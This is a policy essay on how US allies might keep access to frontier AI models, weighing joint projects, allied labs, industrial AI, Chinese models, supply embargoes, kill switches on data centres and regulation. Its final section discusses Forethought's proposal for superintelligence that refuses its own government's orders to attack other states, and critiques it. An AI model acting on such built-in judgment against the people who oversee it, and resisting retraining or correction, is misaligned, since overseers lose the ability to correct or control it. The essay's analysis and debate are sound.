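An ally has a real say only if it can help block important decisions. The agreement would have to name at least a few decisions that the United States could not make alone, above all deploying a new model and cutting off a member, but it would not have to give each ally a veto. Under MacAskill's rule, any four of the nine founders could block a major decision, so Japan could block one if it found three partners.

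Allied governments would also need their own vetted staff inside the project from the start, with access to test results and plans for training models. Otherwise they would hear about a dangerous model only when the Americans chose to tell them.

The ally must also hold something the project needs every day, such as part of the key to the weights or a data centre it can switch off. Britain held nothing like this to back its right of consent under the Quebec Agreement by 1948, when it gave that right up. A licensed copy of a finished model would be useful in a dispute but would give the ally no power over the next model.

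Congress would have to approve the arrangement and exempt its members from the relevant export controls, including the deemed export rule. The companies would also have to sign, since they hold the weights. A later Congress could repeal the approval, but it would do so publicly and knowing that allies could switch off part of the project.

Belfield's partnership falls short mainly because allies would have no vote and all the data centres would be on American soil. MacAskill's design comes much closer, but would require Washington to give up far more. MacAskill argues that the United States might accept because it would still control most decisions, and thinks this is more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI is about to improve extremely fast. That belief could also persuade them to keep everything for themselves.

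## What allies could do if refused

If Washington refuses a joint project, or an ally loses access to models it already uses, the ally needs an outside option, meaning something it can do without an agreement. This option matters even if the ally hopes never to use it, because it determines the worst terms the ally will accept.

Suppose access to the newest American models would be worth $20 billion a year to an ally, and Washington wants concessions on trade and chips in return (the numbers are invented). With no alternative, the ally would gain from any deal that cost it less than $20 billion a year. If it could get $12 billion of that value by running an older Chinese model on its own servers, it would refuse any deal that cost more than $8 billion. The ally could get better terms without ever running the Chinese model, but only if American negotiators believed it would really switch.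 An alternative that takes four years to build would also be little help to a country that lost access suddenly.

### A frontier model without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposed that countries with strong AI research but too little money and compute build frontier models together. By the paper's count, American data centres held the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025. China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined, about 7% of the American total.

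The blueprint puts the cost of the leading training run at about $480 million in 2025 and the leading cluster of chips at $3 billion. Training costs had been multiplying by 2.4 each year and cluster costs by 1.9. If those trends continue, a single run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the cluster $20.6 billion. These estimates are low because they leave out salaries and cover only one run and one cluster, while a developer carries out many experiments and failed attempts for each model it sells. Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, compared with $1.1 billion on the blueprint's trend.

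Abecassis and colleagues do not think the partners need to match American spending. They propose that the partners combine Europe's public supercomputers, share the cost of preparing data, and bet on new methods, especially ones that make models more reliable. They also hope to bring researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for California years ago, so it is a better guide to where researchers come from than to where they would be willing to live.

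The computing capacity is already behind schedule. In the blueprint, Europe was expected to have five "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 specialised chips, by 2027. The European Commission opened the tender for them only in July 2026, and the first are unlikely to operate before mid-2028, according to Brookings.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written in the days after the June cut-off, estimates a far higher cost of about $500 billion over four years. Most of the money would buy roughly three million Nvidia Blackwell chips and the data centres to hold them.

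| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit opposition, such as electricity subsidies and money for host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff, including about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each | $65 billion |
| Teams and technology from existing developers such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Rented and requisitioned compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
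| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The two estimates differ so much mainly because the blueprint prices one cluster, while Leicht prices a whole developer with about as much compute as one major American laboratory has scheduled. Leicht admits that the numbers could be far off but is fairly confident of their order of magnitude. Even $500 billion is only $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest in 2026. A large group of rich countries could borrow that much.

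### Why Leicht doubts it will happen

An allied project would have to buy its most important equipment, AI chips, from the United States, the country it was trying to become independent of. Britain did not have this problem when it built its atomic bomb. Nvidia would like more large customers, and Leicht thinks the company might persuade the White House to allow the sales at first. But the US government restricted Fable 5 because it feared misuse, so it would have little reason to license three million chips for a foreign model it could not control.

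The project would also need American coding models from the start, because AI agents already do much of the work inside frontier laboratories, writing and running code for experiments. Until the allies had a good coding model of their own, their expensive researchers would work more slowly than their former colleagues. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Leicht's best hope is that OpenAI would sign a large contract with the project before Washington took the project seriously.

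Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" to protect the project's chip supply. If the United States stopped Nvidia from supplying the project, members would stop supplying lithography machines, materials and perhaps memory chips to American industry. Their request would be modest, since they would only be asking Washington to allow a sale. Nvidia would also have reason to support them, because it can't make processors without those supplies.

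But the countries with the most useful supplies may not join. Leicht thinks Japan, South Korea and Britain are unlikely to be reliable members because they depend on American security guarantees, and expects the project to start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Washington could then try to draw members away one at a time, for example by promising one new data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. Leicht would make early contributions impossible to withdraw, so a country that left would lose its share. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) is more hopeful about Britain and argues that it should help other middle powers cooperate.

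Even if everyone stayed, the project would be slow. Leicht hopes for a frontier model within about two years of launch if things go well, but told 80,000 Hours that a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build, so most early work would have to run on rented machines. Finance ministries would be paying for a speculative product with no proven customers, and voters may like AI less each year. Leicht concludes that in the real world "none of this will happen".

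Europe's funding so far supports that conclusion. On 2 December 2026, seven countries launched the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes as a public-private initiative. The non-profit laboratory will get time on public computers and €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Initial funding is over €1 billion and work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. By Leicht's account, Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster, so EFAI's initial funding would cover about a month's rent.

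Other European projects are similarly small. The German innovation agency SPRIND is running a €125 million competition that will pick up to three new laboratories in autumn 2028, each ready to raise about €1 billion. If the blueprint's trend holds, one leading training run would cost several times that by then. The European Commission is also backing EUROPA, an open model in all 24 EU languages. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* (2026) reports that the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen promised it would show that Europe "can match the best". These projects may train good researchers and produce useful models, but none could replace Mythos for an ally that lost access to it next year.

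### Staying a few months behind

A cheaper plan is to build a "fast-follower", a developer that stays some months behind the frontier by copying what works. Leicht thinks this fails whether or not Washington restricts access. A follower can't study or distil the best American models if they are kept secret, so it will fall further behind, and if they are available, an ally can just buy them. Abecassis and colleagues also warn against relying on this approach, but they think a serious attempt at the frontier is worthwhile even if it fails, because it would leave behind trained people, data and computing capacity.

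Leicht's choice between complete restriction and open sale leaves out temporary and selective restrictions, both of which happened in 2026. Washington cut off Fable 5 for less than three weeks before letting Anthropic sell it to everyone again, but Mythos 5 at first went back only to selected American organisations. A hospital or ministry with a decent domestic model could have kept working through those weeks, although its security team would still have lacked Mythos. Leicht accepts that followers slightly weaken American developers' leverage and protect sensitive data, and would encourage them where doing so takes no huge public project. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, admired *The Moonshot* but warned that it "risks, inadvertently, being a case for doing nothing".

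### Attracting part of an American laboratory

Allies might try to attract an existing laboratory instead of starting one. Some Europeans had this idea in early 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht explains why the company could not easily move. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service in the United States, while the EU's network of public supercomputers had roughly 57,000 AI chips. Anthropic also wanted to go public in the United States before OpenAI did. If it left, the US government could use export controls to cut it off from its American data centres. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* compares the shock of such a move to that of Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada.

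A public invitation would not help Anthropic either. The administration knows the company can't leave, so the offer would give Anthropic no bargaining power and make it look disloyal. Leicht recommends that allies quietly attract a sizeable minority of American developers' activity. Allied governments could sign long contracts for their own use of the models, let developers train on copyrighted material as freely as in the United States, lower corporate taxes, and encourage pension funds to invest. They would also have to reassure Washington, perhaps by letting it limit what technology could move.

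This is cheaper than building a laboratory and could start within months. It goes a little further than a compute-for-access deal because the ally would also get researchers, intellectual property and some tax revenue. An ally whose citizens had worked on a frontier model would find it easier to start a project later. But a developer could fill an office in Paris or Toronto with sales staff and keep all its training in California, which Leicht calls the main failure to avoid. And if Washington can veto the transfer of important technology, the ally would gain least in the areas where it most needs an alternative.

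### Pooled industrial AI

Brookings proposes that allies give up on matching the United States in general-purpose AI and build enough of their own AI in one area to keep some choice. Under this approach, which it calls "modular sovereignty", allies would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, compute and testing, and each would control its own applications. It recommends focusing on industrial AI, which runs robots, factories, power grids and other physical systems. American platforms are less established there, and European, Japanese and Korean manufacturers have decades of experience and data.

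China is a formidable competitor in this field. It accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in use as Japan. Brookings therefore advises against competing on price. A German railway or a Korean hospital system may pay more for a controller that no Chinese company can access, and governments can require this in their contracts.

Japan has already started work on its own models through Noetra, a venture with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are among those taking part in the research. Noetra plans a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robots around 2030. Rival manufacturers can train such models together without sharing their factory records by using federated training. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends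 back only the changes to the model's numbers. A coordinator then averages those changes and sends out an improved copy.

Noetra plans to train on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so it too depends on American export licences. Brookings suggests that allies buy chips together and keep a reserve, support factories such as Japan's Rapidus, design their own chips for running finished models, and keep open-weight models as a backup. It acknowledges that none of this would close the gap in frontier compute. A reserve would at least give the members time, because chips already in Japan would keep working even if Washington stopped issuing licences.

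Money is also a serious obstacle. Brookings thinks the effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and that existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Its best idea for closing the gap is to use money governments already spend. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing half a percent of that to allied industrial AI would create €10 billion of annual demand, as much as the EU and its members have offered for the gigafactories in total. Firms could borrow against these orders, as Airbus did with its first aircraft orders. But trade rules limit how far governments can favour some foreign suppliers over others, and European governments would have to stop insisting on their own national champions.

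Pooled industrial AI is more credible than a $500 billion frontier project because it can begin with a few governments and companies and grow. It also gives the United States less reason to retaliate, though Brookings still expects Washington to consider tougher licence terms for chips. Pooled industrial AI could keep allied factories and railways running on systems that nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch off, but it would not find the flaws in a bank's software that an attacker with a frontier model could exploit.

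### Turning to China

The most confrontational plan comes from an essay published by Forethought. It assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and that the United States could end up with nearly all the world's economic output. It advises allies to use their chips, diplomacy and military support as leverage, since the United States needs them to stay ahead of China. It advises against building their own frontier model because they would struggle to catch up.

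Without an alternative to the United States, allies can only ask for access and hope to get it. Forethought argues that they should build a relationship with China and be willing to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment instead of selling them to the United States, if Washington denies them the AI they need for their security.

In the mild form of this option, an ally can already download a Chinese open-weight model and run it cheaply on its own servers without changing its alliances. In January, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, put China roughly six months behind the United States, and Leicht said in June that its open models would be "an attractive back-up" for some purposes, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026) found the popular Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 on sale at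 $1.15 per million output tokens, when Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. The ally would have to check the model for hidden weaknesses, and Chinese developers could stop publishing their best work. Still, for most office work, this is the alternative an ally could adopt fastest, and American negotiators have no reason to doubt that an ally could do so.

Switching to China's side is much less plausible. Japan and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection against China, and South Korea relies on it for protection against China's ally North Korea. European countries are further from China but need American help against Russia, which China supports economically. An ally that switched would give up that protection to depend on another country that could also withhold its best models. Chatham House considers deliberately aligning with either the United States or China the most coherent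 path for many middle powers, but a country with an American defence treaty has largely made that choice already.

The threat might also cause the refusal it is meant to prevent. American officials worry about leaks to China, so an ally that openly prepares to trade with Beijing gives them a reason to exclude it. Turkey had been an F-35 partner for years, but lost the aircraft after buying a Russian air defence system. The UAE got American chips only after G42 gave up its Chinese equipment and investments. Forethought recognises that allied politicians are far from considering selling chipmaking machines to China today, and expects this to change only if governments become convinced of AI's military importance.

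### Withholding supplies

Allies could also stop supplying the United States without supplying China. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht called using this leverage "economically suicidal" and warned that countries might try it anyway if they became desperate enough. The coercion shield in *The Moonshot*, published five months later, relies on the same threat. Leicht defends it by arguing that many countries would act together for a narrow purpose, and that Nvidia would plead their case. That makes the threat more believable, but carrying it out would damage allies' economies just as much.

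The United States could retaliate well beyond AI by imposing tariffs, sharing less intelligence or withdrawing weapons and troops. Most allies would feel those losses before American laboratories felt a shortage of new lithography machines. If an ally such as South Korea accepted a separate deal, the pressure on the United States might not fall by much, because ASML's machines would still be irreplaceable. But the Netherlands would face retaliation with one partner fewer, and the other allies would have more reason to settle.

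Even a successful threat to cut off supplies can weaken an ally's leverage, because it gives the other country a reason to develop its own. After Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). American officials already want more factories at home and would find it easier to fund them after an allied embargo.

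Brookings argues that allies' positions in the supply chain "should not be treated as instruments of pressure", because that would cause the confrontation allies want to avoid. This is probably good diplomatic advice. But mutual dependence restrains Washington only if officials think cutting off an ally might disrupt supplies, and in June they seem hardly to have considered the allies. Allied governments could raise this risk privately before a crisis, and restrict supplies only if a cut-off is prolonged and deliberate.

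### Switches on American data centres

Forethought also considers what happens if the United States makes a deal and later stops needing it. Suppose allies supply chips for ten years in return for equal access to AI. In the seventh year, American companies develop a system that can design and run chip factories without foreign help. Withholding chips would no longer hurt the United States much, so Washington would lose little by ending the allies' access.

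The essay proposes that allies demand, as part of the deal, the means to disable American data centres, so that they could destroy the machines running American AI if the United States withdrew access. A related idea is to put data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. The threat would still work after chips had stopped giving allies leverage, and it would take effect immediately, unlike an export ban.

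But no American government is likely to accept this while it can still get chips on ordinary commercial terms. A foreign power that destroyed data centres on American soil would start a war with a nuclear-armed country, so Washington might doubt that Denmark or Japan would do it. The switch would also be dangerous even if nobody meant to use it. Chinese hackers could try to trigger it, or an ally could mistake a technical failure for a cut-off. Hospitals and power companies around the world, including the ally's own, might rely on the same machines. MacAskill's proposal for kill switches inside a jointly owned project has some of the same risks, but the project's members would at least have agreed rules for using them. Forethought itself places the demand late in the process, after the world has understood how much is at stake.

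### Whether regulation gives allies bargaining power

Allies could make access to their markets conditional on developers' behaviour. Most have not tried, though the EU is the main exception. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined, which included risk assessment and incident reporting. Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

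Whether European rules change a model worldwide depends on what they require. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of the debate. If a rule mostly requires documents, a developer can write fuller documentation for Europe and leave the model unchanged. If it requires safety measures built into the model, as much of the EU's code of practice does, making a separate version for each market may cost more than applying the measures everywhere.

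Leicht argues in a January essay that such influence is running out. European regulators had their best chance when few politicians paid attention to technology rules. Now, Leicht says, a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the US administration to intervene, and European governments must fear retaliation in trade or defence. The rules also backfire in American politics, where opponents dismiss safety proposals as European imports. Governments that use their limited influence to make AI safer for everyone also have less left to secure access for their own countries.

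The point about American politics is more about the reputation of AI safety campaigners than about what an ally can get in a negotiation. Leicht also accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's code is an effective tool. The EU's powers may have helped its cybersecurity agency get Mythos, though we can't tell from the dates. But a regulator can forbid the sale of a model much more easily than it can make a company supply one. If Brussels banned Fable because Washington had withheld Mythos, European businesses would have neither model.

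Allies can therefore use rules more effectively to get information than to get access. Reporting test results or serious incidents takes a developer little effort, and if it were required, European officials would learn what was coming before the model was on sale. Brookings fairly describes regulation without independent capability as "dependence management", but an ally that will depend on American models for years has good reason to manage that dependence well.

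### AI that refuses to subjugate other states

Forethought's last proposal applies if all this leverage fails and the United States is about to become overwhelmingly powerful. Allies should first demand a pause. If Washington refuses, they should ask it to design superintelligence that will not attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, no matter who orders it to. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. In another version, the AI would guarantee allies equal access to frontier models so that they would not fall so far behind.

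Allies would offer peace and continued economic cooperation in return. In Forethought's optimistic case, the United States would give up little by agreeing, because it has no great wish to conquer its allies. A later president could break a promise, but that would be much harder if the AI refused to help, since by then almost every military operation might depend on AI.

A model's refusal to act against an ally would protect that ally only if it survived everything the US government might do to remove it. Suppose Washington lets Japanese inspectors watch a model's training and test it on thousands of orders to blockade Japan or sabotage its power grid, and the model refuses every one. American engineers could still retrain it the next day, switch it off, use another model that the inspectors never saw, or build a stronger one without the restriction. The inspectors would therefore need to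 know about every powerful model and data centre in the United States, and be confident that no combination of people and machines could defeat the model that refuses. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

If the inspectors could somehow establish that, the United States would have given an AI permanent military and political power, which might be a far worse risk than the one allies wanted to remove. The designers would have to define an attack on sovereignty in advance, including whether tariffs, spying or a refusal to sell models counted. If they got the definition wrong, or the system misread it, nobody could correct the mistake.

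Forethought expects that any realistic version would come gradually, as governments gave more control to AI systems with such limits. It advises allies to start early with two smaller requests, because their influence will shrink as the American lead grows. They would ask the United States to show them the instructions that govern powerful models in its government, and to design military AI to obey international law. Allies could check some of this without solving the larger problem. But current American policy is moving in the opposite direction. The administration wants to prevent companies from blocking AI systems that its personnel depend on, and a model that refused American orders in order to protect another country would block its personnel in the same way.
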